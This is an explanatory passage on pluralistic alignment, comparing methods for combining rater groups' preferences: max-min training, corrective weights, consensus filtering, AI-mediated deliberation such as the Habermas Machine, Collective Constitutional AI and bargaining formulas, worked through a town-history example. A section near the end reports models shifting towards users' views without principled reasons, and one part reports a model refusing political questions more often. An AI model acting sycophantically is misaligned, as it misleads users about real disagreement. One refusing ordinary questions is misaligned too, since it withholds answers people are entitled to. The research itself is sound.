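In a small test, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write film reviews for a simulated population in which 80% preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Training on a single reward model produced positive reviews that did not meet the preference for brevity. The max-min version produced reviews that were positive and short. However, these two preferences are easy to satisfy together, unlike those in the town-history example, where no response is the favourite of both groups.

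A larger test used the model Tulu2-7B and three pairs of groups. GPT-4 simulated the raters and judged the results. The table shows how often the smaller group's judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's. When the groups were equal in size, it shows the result for the group that was the minority in the unequal version.

| Pair of groups | Max-min training | One reward model, equal groups | One reward model, 10:1 groups |
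|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| P2 | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| P3 | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

Max-min training did much better than a single reward model trained on ten times as many majority raters as minority raters. But the researchers seem to have trained the max-min model on groups of equal size, so the fairer comparison is with the middle column, where max-min training leads by 2 to 8 points. With only 50 test prompts, differences of that size could be due to chance.

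*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar principle to DPO. The method minimises the loss of the group whose comparisons the model predicts worst. After each training example, the algorithm raises the weight of that example's group by an amount that depends on the loss, then rescales all the weights to add up to one. Groups whose losses accumulate faster therefore gain weight. A correction for group size keeps a group from being disadvantaged because it supplied less data.

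A version with a different loss function, tested with the small model Gemma-2B on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, improved accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries. The weights rose for the second and fifth groups, which are Egypt and Japan if the numbering follows the paper's list. Japan had supplied the most data of the five, and its weight would have risen because the model predicted its answers badly, which is different from historical exclusion.

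Ramesh and colleagues also put the group's name in the prompt, so the model could learn a different answer for each country. The method therefore mainly makes sure that the model learns each group's preferences equally well, and doesn't have to settle conflicts between groups.

### Max-min training in the town-history example

If every user must get the same policy, max-min training and corrective weighting can pull in opposite directions. Suppose that the policy gives C with probability q and P otherwise, and ignore the penalty for drift. A member of M then gets an average utility of 1 − 0.3q, and a member of E gets q. The lower of the two is highest when they are equal:

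1 − 0.3q = q, so q = 1/1.3 = 10/13.

The policy gives C about 77% of the time and P about 23%, and everyone gets an average utility of 0.77. If it always gave C, members of E would get 1 and members of M only 0.7, so M would be the worst-off group. The max-min rule therefore includes some P to raise M's utility.

We can also find the weights that this policy implies. Let λ be E's share of the total weight. A policy that maximises weighted utility mixes P and C only if they have the same weighted value:

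1 − λ = 0.7(1 − λ) + λ, so λ = 3/13.

This gives E about 23% of the weight, slightly more than its 20% share of the rater pool but well below its 40% share of the population. With population weights, the policy that maximises average utility always gives C, which is better for E. Protecting the worst-off group therefore does not necessarily give an excluded group more weight.

The same principle gives E a different weight if the developer applies it to prediction errors instead of utilities. Suppose the developer applied Ramesh and colleagues' method to this example with the DPO loss, with all three pairs compared equally often and no group names in the prompts. The worst group's loss would be lowest with the groups weighted equally, so E would get 50% of the weight instead of 23%. Comparisons don't record that M loses little by getting C, so the two groups' objections count as equally strong.

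Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that a max-min goal may be too conservative and reduce average performance. They suggest a setting that trades the worst-off group's performance against the average. *APPA* (2026) makes a similar criticism of training on the lowest group reward, and instead gives badly served groups more weight without letting any other group's weight fall to zero.

### Designated groups and badly served people

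Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, separate a fixed priority for a chosen group from a changing priority for whoever the training data represents worst. In their setting, an AI model predicts most people's preferences and a developer can afford to ask people directly about only some of them. The value of asking person i one more question is roughly

expected reduction in error × wᵢ × (Uᵢ + 0.5)^(ρ − 1),

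where wᵢ is the person's fixed weight and Uᵢ is how accurately the data represents that person, on a scale up to 1. At ρ = 1, the last factor disappears and only the expected improvement and the fixed weight matter. At ρ = −5, someone with a U of 0.8 gets about 1.6 times the priority of someone with a U of 0.9, other things being equal.

As ρ becomes more negative, the rule gives more priority to the worst-represented people. Ding and colleagues prove that if only one allocation of questions is best for the worst-represented person, a sufficiently negative ρ leads to that allocation regardless of the fixed weights. Doubling an excluded group's weight may therefore have no effect under a strict worst-off rule.

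When ρ was 1 and a tenth of the people had double weight, that group received more than a third of the questions. The method always selects the most valuable remaining question, so the higher weight put many of the group's questions ahead of other people's. The accuracy of the data about the group rose by 9 to 10 percentage points, while average accuracy fell both overall and for the worst-represented tenth. When the double weight was combined with ρ = −5, the group still gained about 4 points compared with equal weights at ρ = 1, and the overall average fell by at most 0.2 points.

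These effects had almost disappeared after the policy was trained. Ding and colleagues compared four combinations of weights and ρ on two datasets, and no measure of how well the model predicted the preferences of people in the training data varied by more than 0.13 points. The preferences were synthetic, and the researchers chose the priority group at random. The study therefore shows how priorities affect data collection, but gives little evidence that they change what a trained model does.

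### Where published methods get their weights

No published alignment method appears to derive its weights from a measure of past exclusion. Some use the word "historical" to mean the history of the training run. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) give more weight to groups whose preferences the model has matched poorly in earlier rounds. For two groups with past scores of 0.8 and 0.6, their formula gives weights of about 12% and 88%. If the groups' current rewards are nearly equal, the method uses a plain average instead. A group with a long history of exclusion would get no extra weight if the model already matched its answers.

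Other methods also rely on current differences in preferences or on past decisions. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains separate reward models for minority views. It discards comparisons on which a general reward model agrees with the minority, and gives lower weights to divergent preferences. *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, by Shapira, Xiong and Singh, describes methods that can learn the weights from past decisions. If those decisions neglected a group, the learned weights would probably neglect it too.

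A developer who wanted to weight groups by how much they have been excluded would have to decide which kind of exclusion to measure. Years of absence from rater pools, loss of land and barriers to voting would give different numbers, and none of them converts directly into a number of votes.

### The case for equal say

The most direct objection is that everybody should have an equal say. The law professor Jonathan Turley, in *Vote Reparations* (2020), argues that Hasbrouck's proposal would undo decades of civil-rights litigation in defence of "one man, one vote". Horace Cooper, quoted in the National Center for Public Policy Research's *Racist Vote Reparations Scheme Rebuked* (2021), says double counting "obliterates" that ideal.

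Hasbrouck replies in effect that current elections don't meet the ideal, because white votes already count for more. That is a good reason to restore equality, but population weights already do that in a rater pool. A defender of weights above population share has to argue that equal influence today is unfair after unequal influence in the past, or that it leaves a permanent minority without protection.

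Another reply is that raters aren't voters. If developers use raters' judgments as evidence about a harm, they can give more weight to the raters who recognise it better without taking away anyone's rights, just as a hospital can consult a specialist without wronging its other staff. This reply fails when the developer presents the result as the public's decision. In Coyne's terms, raters then hold a kind of authority, and unequal votes need a political justification.

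Equal votes can also protect minorities if the developer changes the voting rule. In the example, the Borda rule chooses C with population weights alone, and cumulative voting lets E win the prompts it cares about most. The equal-say objection is therefore strong for a group of E's size but weaker for a group with 10% of the population, which would lose on the town's history under both majority voting and the Borda rule.

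### Membership, control and backlash

Someone also has to set the weights and decide when they end. In Gordon and colleagues' study, 12 of the 18 moderators who chose juries were white, so even the diverse juries reflected the judgement of a mostly white group. Gordon and colleagues warn that a practitioner could exclude a relevant group or choose prejudiced jurors. They recommend publishing the jury's composition and letting people test how other juries would decide. Shapira and colleagues offer a small set of policies that perform well under a wide range of aggregation rules, so that people can compare results before they commit to one. Neither proposal sets an end date for the weights, but a developer could require a new justification for them at each round of training.

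It may be unclear who belongs to a group that receives extra weight. Hasbrouck includes all Black residents, regardless of when their ancestors arrived, but leaves the list of other eligible groups open. If two groups each get double weight, a rater who belongs to both could count two, three or four times, depending on how the developer combines the weights. Extra influence or pay could also give people a reason to claim membership. Munir and colleagues find that datasets often reduce identity to binary or coarse categories, which would make decisions about membership even cruder. Shapira and colleagues' method represents disagreement without group labels, but it can't give extra weight to a particular group.

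Even when it is clear who belongs to a group, its members may disagree. Group weights then amplify the group's internal majority, including its influence over the group's own dissenters. A method from Brodkey and colleagues measures this problem by comparing the average utility members would get if each had their own favourite response with the average under the best single policy for the group. If three quarters of a group value only C and the rest value only P, each at 1, the best single policy gives an average of 0.75 instead of 1. Jury learning reduces the problem by modelling individuals and showing how they differ from the rest of their group, but it still has to reach one verdict.

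Extra weight can also put a heavy burden on a few raters. At the majority threshold, the 20 members of E carry as much total weight as the 80 members of M, so a mistake by a member of E matters four times as much as one by a member of M. Members of E may also have to read more material that attacks them, and a data leak could expose private details such as their sexual orientation. Recruiting more members of E is better where possible. With 40 in a pool of 100, each would need only 1.5 times the weight of a member of M to reach the threshold, and the effective sample size would be 96 instead of 64.

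Finally, corrective weights may provoke a backlash. *Algorithmic Reparation* predicts the kind of resistance that affirmative action has met, especially from people who believe that society already rewards merit. The reaction to Hasbrouck's article supports that prediction. A backlash could lead a company to abandon the weights before they achieved anything, though it wouldn't show that they were unjust. A company could avoid a backlash by keeping its weights secret, but then no one outside the company, including the excluded group, could check what it had done.

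## Consensus through deliberation and drafted statements

Weights change how much each group's judgements count, but not people's opinions or the available responses. Deliberation can change both, because people explain their reasons and someone drafts a position that more of them can accept. The developer then trains the model on the result.

### Filtering out disagreement

Some developers reach a "consensus" without asking raters to deliberate or propose new responses. They use consensus filtering, which means training only on items where all raters already agreed. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that this teaches models to imitate a consensus that doesn't exist.

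In the town-history example, suppose that three raters from the original pool compare P with C. All three agree 52% of the time (0.8³ + 0.2³), and P wins 98.5% of those unanimous labels. E's preference supplies the other 1.5% of the training labels for this pair, compared with 10.4% under majority voting. With a very large panel, raters disagree on every comparison that involves P, so those comparisons are dropped and only C's win over R remains. Training then discourages refusals but doesn't teach the model to choose between P and C, so the model keeps the tendency it learned from a written record that came mostly from M.

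### Adding an option and changing minds

Negotiated consensus deals with the disputed items instead of discarding them. One argument for it is that a vote can only choose among the options on the ballot. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Britain's 2016 referendum on the European Union, which offered voters the status quo or a clean break. Voters could not choose an intermediate arrangement, which might have had wider support.

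Discussion between M and E might produce a fourth response, D, which describes what the founders built and then states plainly whom they drove off the land. Suppose members of both groups value D at 0.9. D is nobody's first choice, but its average utility across the population is 0.90, compared with 0.82 for C and 0.60 for P.

People may also accept a result they didn't rank first if they have heard the reasons for it and think the procedure was fair. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) draws on the philosopher Iason Gabriel's argument that the task is to find principles that people widely regard as fair, rather than the one true moral theory. The essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes how the United States changed its rules for allocating donated kidneys. The old system relied on waiting time and expected years of life gained, and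 critics thought it unfair to some patients. Patients, experts and advocates took part in many rounds of consultation over 20 years, which led to a ten-variable formula that doctors and patient groups praised.

Supporters can add that nobody has to decide how much a member of E should count, but this advantage is limited because the organisers still decide who takes part. A discussion among four members of M and one of E will probably go differently from one among three of M and two of E. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) expect that developers may need to weight stakeholder groups differently at different stages of development, and suggest that a deliberative council with expert advisers could set those weights.

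### How a language model drafts a group statement

Discussion among large numbers of people is slow and hard to organise, so researchers have tried using a language model as a mediator. The full procedure has six steps.

1. Each person privately writes an opinion on a question.
2. A language model receives all the opinions and drafts several candidate statements.
3. A reward model takes one person's opinion at a time and predicts how that person would rank the drafts.
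4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks the best drafts to show the group.
5. People rank these drafts themselves, and each person privately writes a critique of the winner.
6. The language model redrafts the statement using the opinions and critiques, the group ranks the new versions, and everyone chooses between the original winner and the revised one.

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) introduced the method, without critiques, in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. They recruited 3,211 people in the UK, divided into 746 groups, to write opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, wrote 16 drafts, and the system chose the one with the highest predicted average agreement.

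Groups preferred these statements to ones from the same model without special training more than 70% of the time. Participants also rated their favourite machine draft above their favourite opinion by another group member 65% of the time, though those members had not been trying to write a consensus statement. On questions that had divided a group, at least one draft won everyone's agreement 40.8% of the time.

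To test whether the statements depended on the group's opinions, the researchers silently left one or two members' opinions out of the prompt for some drafts. On a seven-point scale, the people left out agreed with the result about half a point less than the others, but rated its quality about the same. This is good evidence that the drafts reflected the specific opinions in the prompt. It also means a person whose opinion never reaches the model is likely to find the "consensus" less acceptable.

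Bakker and colleagues tried choosing drafts by the predicted agreement of the most dissatisfied person instead of the average, and found no reliable difference. In principle, the two rules can give different results. In a group of four members of M and one of E, P has a higher average than C, but the worst-off person does better with C. The null result may mean that the drafts were already compromises, so the choice of rule made little difference.

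### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues added the critiques and changed the voting rule in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named the system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

The new rule, the Schulze method, uses only rankings. If one draft beats each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote, the method picks it, and near-duplicate drafts can't split the vote. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* explains the advantage over averaging predicted agreement, which assumes that strength of feeling can be compared between people and may reward those who exaggerate.

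However, the change can disadvantage minorities. In a group of three members of M and two of E, with P, C and D as the drafts, averaging selects D, but the Schulze method selects P because the three members of M prefer it to both of the others. D wins only if the model never drafts P or if discussion changes somebody's mind. The system's protection for E therefore depends on the drafting and the critiques, since the vote follows the majority.

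The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six, trained one person in each as the mediator, and offered mediators a bonus for statements that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, but participants still endorsed the machine's more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. The mediators weren't professionals and the comparison involved no critiques, so it is weak evidence of how a skilled mediator would do over several rounds.

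The critiques improved the statements. In three further sets of groups, participants preferred the revised version to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have preferred it because they had put more work into it, so the researchers ran a control in which everyone wrote critiques, then ranked statements from a model that was given the critiques and from one that wasn't. Participants still gave higher rankings to the statements that used the critiques.

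Opinions within groups also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of people on each side, so a four-to-one split scores 60 points. The gap grew by about eight points on average, and in one set of groups the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. When 372 other people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, agreement didn't increase. In an exploratory analysis, opinions converged similarly in rounds that human mediators had won, so the cause may be mediation in general rather than the AI in particular.

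The team repeated the procedure in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people representative of the UK population. Agreement within groups rose again. On five of the nine questions, there was some evidence that opinion shifted in the same direction across groups. Support for reducing the prison population, for example, rose from 60% to 75%, but views on Brexit didn't move. The assembly shows that the result wasn't limited to crowdworkers, but it didn't include the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies usually hear.

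### What happened to minority views

Tessler and colleagues estimated how much each side influenced the statements by converting opinions and statements into numerical representations and placing them on a line between "agree" and "disagree". On average, the minority made up 29% of a group. Minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statement and 0.36 in the revised one, so the critiques raised their weight above their share of the group.

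This measure shows where a statement falls between the two sides, but not whether it includes a particular claim. A history of the town could fall in the middle by referring vaguely to "difficult relations" without mentioning the expulsion. The measure is also rough, because positions on the line explained only about 41% of the variation in people's ratings. Independent judges found no significant difference in how well the machine's statements and those of the human mediators included the minority's view.

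People's opinions moved in the opposite direction from the statements, toward the majority. Of the rounds that began with disagreement, the majority grew in 29% to 32% and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. If everyone had been equally likely to switch sides, the minority should have grown more often, because more people could have joined it. So members of the minority must have been more likely to change their minds.

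That could be persuasion or conformity. Several findings count against simple pressure. Participants wrote in private and never met, and according to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* they almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. Groups that saw more majority-leaning statements didn't shift significantly more towards the majority. But people can conform without feeling pushed, and a dissenter can learn where the others stand from a statement labelled as the group's opinion.

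The "minority" here is also just whoever was outnumbered on a given question. A pensioner who opposed lowering the voting age counted as a minority in one group and might have been in the majority in the next. The figures don't show how members of historically excluded groups fared. They might have more reason to distrust a mediator, or be more used to settling for less.

Critics have also questioned whether people should deliberate without meeting. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts that the findings are statistically sound but argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. Private mediation protects people from social pressure but gives them little chance to build trust. That could be a serious loss for M and E, who have a grievance to settle as well as a text to write.

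### Collective Constitutional AI

The Habermas Machine experiments ended with a group statement, which a developer would still have to turn into training data. For Collective Constitutional AI, the Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic asked 1,002 US adults to choose rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result.

Participants used Polis, an online platform on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, which left 275. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that participants didn't discuss the statements with one another, so the process was a negotiation only in a loose sense.

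Polis looks for groups of people who vote alike. It first uses a statistical method, principal components analysis, to place each person on a two-dimensional map according to their votes. A clustering algorithm then divides the map into groups, without using any demographic information. There were two groups in this case, one with about two thirds of the voters. The researchers scored each statement by its group-aware consensus:

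score = (share of group 1 who agree) × (share of group 2 who agree).

Both groups count equally, whatever their size. If 90% of each agree, the score is 0.81, but if 99% of one and 50% of the other agree, it is about 0.50. Anthropic's existing "standard" constitution contained 95 separate ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they also had 95 ideas, which put the threshold at 0.723. A statement therefore needed about 85% support in both groups, or more in one to offset less in the other. After merging similar statements, the researchers had a public constitution of 75 principles.

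About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the pretraining data and random seeds.

| Measure | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test, accuracy | 72.3% | 72.4% |
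| School mathematics test, accuracy | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Social bias | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |
| Similarity to Americans' political opinions | 2 to 3 points lower for every group | 2 to 3 points higher for every group |

The two models were equally capable, and the public one was less biased, especially on disability. When raters compared how harmful the models were, the scores differed by 22 points, a barely significant gap that corresponds to one model winning about 53% of comparisons. The paper calls this score harmlessness in its text and harmfulness in its table, so it is unclear which model did better.

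The last row of the table shows that the public model's answers to political questions were less like those of every political group, which is awkward for a method meant to give the public a say. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model refused such questions more often, probably due to the principles about impartiality. A consensus that a model should be neutral can therefore make its political answers less representative of every group.

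None of these tests measured how closely the model followed its 75 principles. *C3AI* (2025) points out that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any specific principle. The principles are also unranked, so the model has to resolve conflicts between them during training. Halpern and colleagues note that constitutional AI and its variants all require discretion to resolve such conflicts.

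### Claims that lack cross-group support

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the collective process is still a kind of majority rule, because principles that most participants choose would govern everyone. This isn't quite right, because the score can block a statement that has a large majority. A hypothetical vote in the town, with M and E as the two opinion groups, shows how.

| Statement | M who agree | E who agree | Population who agree | Score | Result |
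|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histories should say who lost land when the town began | 60% | 100% | 76% | 0.60 | Dropped |
| Short histories should leave out painful events | 90% | 5% | 56% | 0.05 | Dropped |
| Histories should be honest and respectful | 98% | 97% | 98% | 0.95 | Kept |

The score protects E from the second statement, which would pass a majority vote. But it also drops the first, which matters most to E and which 76% of the population supports. Requiring cross-group support gives each group something close to a veto, which favours whoever is content with the existing position. If the model already writes histories like P, M keeps what it wants when both disputed statements are dropped.

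Something similar may have happened in the real process. The researchers started the voting with 21 statements of their own, including one that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities and another that it should actively address historical injustices. Neither is among the final 75 principles, presumably because both scored below the researchers' threshold for selection. Statements about equal treatment and about accepting people of all races, ages and religions were selected, so the process seems to have found agreement on treating everyone alike but not on redressing past injustices.

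The veto is also limited to groups that the algorithm finds. Suppose an excluded group is 5% of the population and falls entirely within one of two equal clusters, making up 10% of that cluster. A rule that all its members oppose and everyone else supports then scores 0.90 and passes easily. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* is right about a group in this position. More clusters might give the group a say, but they would make it harder for any statement to pass. With 85% support in each cluster, a statement scores about 0.72 with two clusters and 0.61 with three.

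People outside the process have no vote. The sample matched US adults on age, gender, income and region, but the researchers couldn't match it on race with the survey company's tools, and they screened out people who hadn't heard of generative AI. The standard constitution, which a few developers wrote, has four principles about avoiding offence to people from non-Western or poorer countries, while the public constitution has none that mentions these groups.

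### A slate instead of one statement

Producing several statements instead of one can keep a group's claim from disappearing. Fish and colleagues propose a process that produces a slate of statements, which may contradict one another. At each step, a language model drafts a statement that suits a large enough bloc of people. The process assigns that bloc to the statement and removes its members from the pool, so the next draft has to suit people who remain.

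With 100 people and five statements, each bloc has 20 members. The process guarantees what Fish and colleagues call balanced justified representation. If at least 20 people would all rate some possible statement "excellent" or better, the process must assign at least one of them a statement that they rate "excellent" or better. The guarantee covers every statement the model could have written, including those it didn't write, provided that the model drafts and predicts perfectly.

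If exactly 20 members of E share a view, the guarantee requires only that one of them get an excellent statement, so the other 19 may not. If 40 share it, at most 19 can miss out. A group with fewer than 20 members has no guarantee unless the slate gets longer, and the size of E depends on whom the organisers recruited.

The results in practice were much better than this minimum. Fish and colleagues collected opinions on abortion policy from 100 US residents and produced five statements. They then divided a second sample of 100 people into equal blocs and asked each person how well their assigned statement captured their view. Of these, 84 answered "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented.

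Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, extended the guarantee to imperfect models, though it weakens as the models' errors grow. They also replaced the fixed number of statements with a limit on total length. If nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite, their rule gives the first opinion nine tenths of the space, because two statements of equal length would be misleading. For the town, a 100-word slate would give E's account 40 words if the participants matched the population, and 20 words if they matched the original rater pool.

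A slate of statements suits a model that answers by laying out several views. It helps less when training has to favour one response, because someone must still choose among the statements.

### Vague wording and unequal voices

Statements that rule nothing out are the easiest for everyone to agree on. The public constitution, for example, contains instructions to choose the response that is "most acceptable", the one that is "most worthwhile" and the one with "the most good qualities". In the invented vote, M and E both want histories to be honest and respectful, but applying that principle could lead M to choose P and E to choose C. Huang and colleagues recognise that people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to implement it. They suggest showing participants examples of model behaviour and asking them to judge specific cases.

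The problem may get worse in larger groups. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* warns that a system built to maximise endorsement could produce short, bland statements in groups much larger than the five-person ones in the experiments. Fish and colleagues defined representation so that one statement had to capture each person's whole view, because spreading representation across several statements would have produced vague, inoffensive ones.

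Deliberation also favors people who have time and write well. The essay on AI mediation notes that well-resourced groups can dominate consultations, and that language models may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English. In the Habermas Machine, such an error would amount to miscounting someone's vote. Bakker and colleagues suggest that if people treat confident writing as a sign of quality, confident participants may have more influence on the result, which could worsen existing imbalances of power.

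Proposed remedies include letting participants see and correct the model's predictions of their preferences, and having an AI assistant ask questions that help people explain their views. The essay also suggests adjusting the voting rule to give minorities more influence, which would reintroduce group weights.

For large populations, the essay proposes deliberating in layers. A thousand people could start at 100 tables of ten, then the system would look for common ground within clusters of ten tables, and finally between clusters. People could check the statement at each level, but a minority's view might not survive the first. If a group makes up 20% of the population and seating is random, its members will be a majority at fewer than one table in a hundred. A claim that most people at each table dislike could be dropped before the second round. The organisers could avoid this by seating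 members of the group together at first, so that they bring their own statement to the wider discussion.

### Keeping disagreement visible

A different response is to question whether a model should seek consensus when people really disagree. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that the main danger is a model that agrees with whoever is using it. Such a model might give P to members of M and C to members of E. Each group would get its favourite response, and the answers would look balanced across the population, but nobody would learn that other people disagreed.

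The researchers want models discussing contested values to acknowledge the limits of any one perspective, point out where values conflict, and change position only for a good reason, such as new evidence, rather than because the user insists. In a small test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both tended to shift towards the user's view and scored poorly on whether they had principled reasons for doing so. The scores depend on what the researchers count as principled, which they acknowledge is open to dispute.

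Bao and colleagues tested four models on 91 prompts that involved conflicting goals, disagreement between groups or missing information. The models recognised the difficulty and handled it appropriately, by the researchers' standards, in only 13.7% of responses. The prompts were synthetic and chosen to be hard, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary use, but it suggests that models don't reliably point out disagreement unless they are trained to.

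Showing disagreement also requires identifying what people disagree about. M and E differ over how prominent the expulsion should be in a short history, but they may both accept that it happened. A model that presented the expulsion as E's view, to balance M's, would be presenting a fact as an opinion.

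## Bargaining between groups over weights and outcomes

Two groups may still want different things after discussion. They may then bargain, each accepting something other than its first choice because failing to agree would be worse. Economists have formulas for a fair bargain, and a developer could use one to choose a model's responses or the groups' weights. The results depend heavily on what happens if the groups don't agree.

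### Two formulas for a fair bargain

Game theorists call the outcome of a failed negotiation the disagreement point. Let d_M and d_E be the two groups' utilities there, and u_M and u_E their utilities under a proposed policy. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, showed that under certain conditions the two sides should choose the policy that maximises the product of their gains:

(u_M − d_M) × (u_E − d_E).

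*The Two Person Bargaining Problem* (Narahari, 2012) lists five conditions that the chosen policy must meet. No other policy may be better for one side and at least as good for the other. Neither side may end up worse off than if the talks had failed. Two sides in identical positions must get equal gains. Rescaling one side's utilities must not change the choice, and neither must removing an option that the sides wouldn't have chosen.

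The condition about scale means that nobody has to compare utilities between the groups, as they would when averaging them. If we multiply all of E's utilities by ten, every product also grows tenfold and the same policy wins. But the formula still requires a measure of how strongly each group prefers one response to another. It also ignores group size, so E would get the same bargain with 4% of the population as with 40%. This protects small groups but also lets them block what nearly everyone wants.

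Suppose the model will refuse the town-history question if M and E can't agree, which gives M 0 and E 0.5. E would reject always giving P, because a refusal is better for E. Always giving C produces gains over a refusal of 0.7 for M and 0.5 for E. The product of these gains is 0.35, and no mixture of responses gives a higher product. The Nash bargain is therefore C, although 80% of the rater pool prefers P.

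Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, started from different conditions and reached a different formula. Their solution is the best policy that gives both sides the same fraction of their largest possible gain:

(u_M − d_M) / (M's largest possible gain) = (u_E − d_E) / (E's largest possible gain).

A side's largest possible gain is the most it could gain without leaving the other side worse off than at the disagreement point. If the model refuses when the groups fail to agree, M could gain at most 0.85, from an even mixture of P and C, and E could gain at most 0.5, from C. The solution gives C 92.5% of the time and P 7.5%, so each group gets 85% of its largest possible gain. If the model couldn't write P, the solution would be C every time. M therefore gets a small concession under this formula, but not under Nash's, because P is possible.

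### When the present model is the disagreement point

If negotiations over a model already in use failed, the model would more likely stay as it is. The next table compares three disagreement points. The middle row uses the model produced by light training (β = 1) on the unweighted pool.

| If the talks fail | M's utility then | E's utility then | Nash bargain | Kalai–Smorodinsky bargain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
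| The model refuses | 0 | 0.5 | C always | C 92.5%, P 7.5% |
| The model keeps giving P 64% of the time, C 32% and R 5% | 0.86 | 0.34 | C 41%, P 59% | C 41%, P 59% |
| The model keeps giving P | 1 | 0 | P always | P always |

In the last row, M already has its favourite response and would lose from any change. Nash's theorem covers only cases in which both sides can gain, but P still stays in place because neither side may end up worse off. Even response D, which both groups value at 0.9, would leave M worse off by 0.1. In the middle row, both groups can gain by replacing refusals with C. They share that gain, but M starts so close to its best outcome that it concedes little.

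Both formulas treat M and E identically, but M does better because the model learned from a record that came mostly from M, which makes the disagreement point favor M.

Giving E more weight doesn't solve this. A weighted version of Nash's formula maximises

(u_M − d_M)^(1−w) × (u_E − d_E)^w,

where w is E's share of the bargaining power. If failure means a refusal, the result is C whenever w is at least 3/17, or about 18%. If failure means P, no value of w helps E.

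Weights have more effect when neither side has an existing advantage to protect. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) studies what happens when developers repeatedly retrain a model on its own output, selected according to a mixture of preferences. When the outputs that different people prefer differ enough, the process maximises a weighted Nash product. In simulations of this case, a preference with 30% of the weight ended up with 30% of the output.

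Bargaining over several prompts at once may also help. In one of Nash's examples, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife, and both gain because each values what he gets more than what he gives up. Suppose the present answer to a second prompt gives M 0.5 and E 1, and another answer would give M 1 and E 0.8. If the model changes its answers to both prompts, M's total rises from 1.5 to 1.7 and E's from 1 to 1.8. But E can make such a trade only if some present answers favor E and M wants them changed, and a model that learned mostly from M may give few answers like that.

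Narahari describes several ways to set the disagreement point, including what each side could guarantee itself against a hostile opponent and the result of the threats each side would rationally make. Neither is likely to help E. Its members could refuse to rate responses, but the developer would still have 80 raters from M and a model that gives P. The developer could instead announce that the model will refuse until the groups agree. That would give M a reason to negotiate, but setting the disagreement point this way would favour E, and if the talks failed, nobody would get an answer.

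### Negotiative alignment in Montréal

Mushkani and colleagues recognise that Nash bargaining assumes that the parties bargain on equal terms. Their proposal, negotiative alignment, came out of a study in Montréal between summer 2023 and autumn 2024. They worked through more than 30 community institutions to recruit 35 residents, including wheelchair users, older people, LGBTQIA2+ people and immigrants. The study had no comparison group of majority residents.

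The researchers interviewed 28 participants for 40 to 90 minutes each and drew 12 criteria for a good public space from their answers. Twelve people rated images of 20 streets from 1 to 4 on inclusivity, accessibility, aesthetics and practicality, first alone and then in three discussion groups. Seventeen people ranked seven images on all 12 criteria.

Discussion cleared up some factual misunderstandings, such as whether a street had ramps, but disagreements about values persisted. LGBTQIA2+ participants often favoured lively streets with flags and safe-space signs, while older participants tended to rate the same streets lower because of noise and crowding. The rankings revealed conflicts that the ratings had partly hidden, because participants could no longer give a beautiful street and an accessible one the same score.

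Each demographic group in the ratings had two people, so the figures can't show how wheelchair users or older women in general see the city. Discussion also didn't always protect the people most affected. Wheelchair users had given Rue de la Commune the lowest score for accessibility, but after discussion it got the highest, 4.

The proposed method works in rounds, scoring each design by a weighted average of the groups' preferences before each adjustment to the design or the weights. A rule such as Nash's or Kalai and Smorodinsky's is meant to guide the adjustments. To check whether a group's original view survives, the researchers define an identity-preservation index:

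index = 1 − (Jensen–Shannon divergence between the group's original and current preferences).

The divergence is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap, so an index of 100% means the group's recorded preferences haven't changed.

### What the prototype rewards

The published prototype uses neither bargaining formula. It starts with equal weights, calculates the average rating, and then updates each group's weight:

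new weight = ½ × old weight + ½ × (group's distance from the average / sum of all groups' distances).

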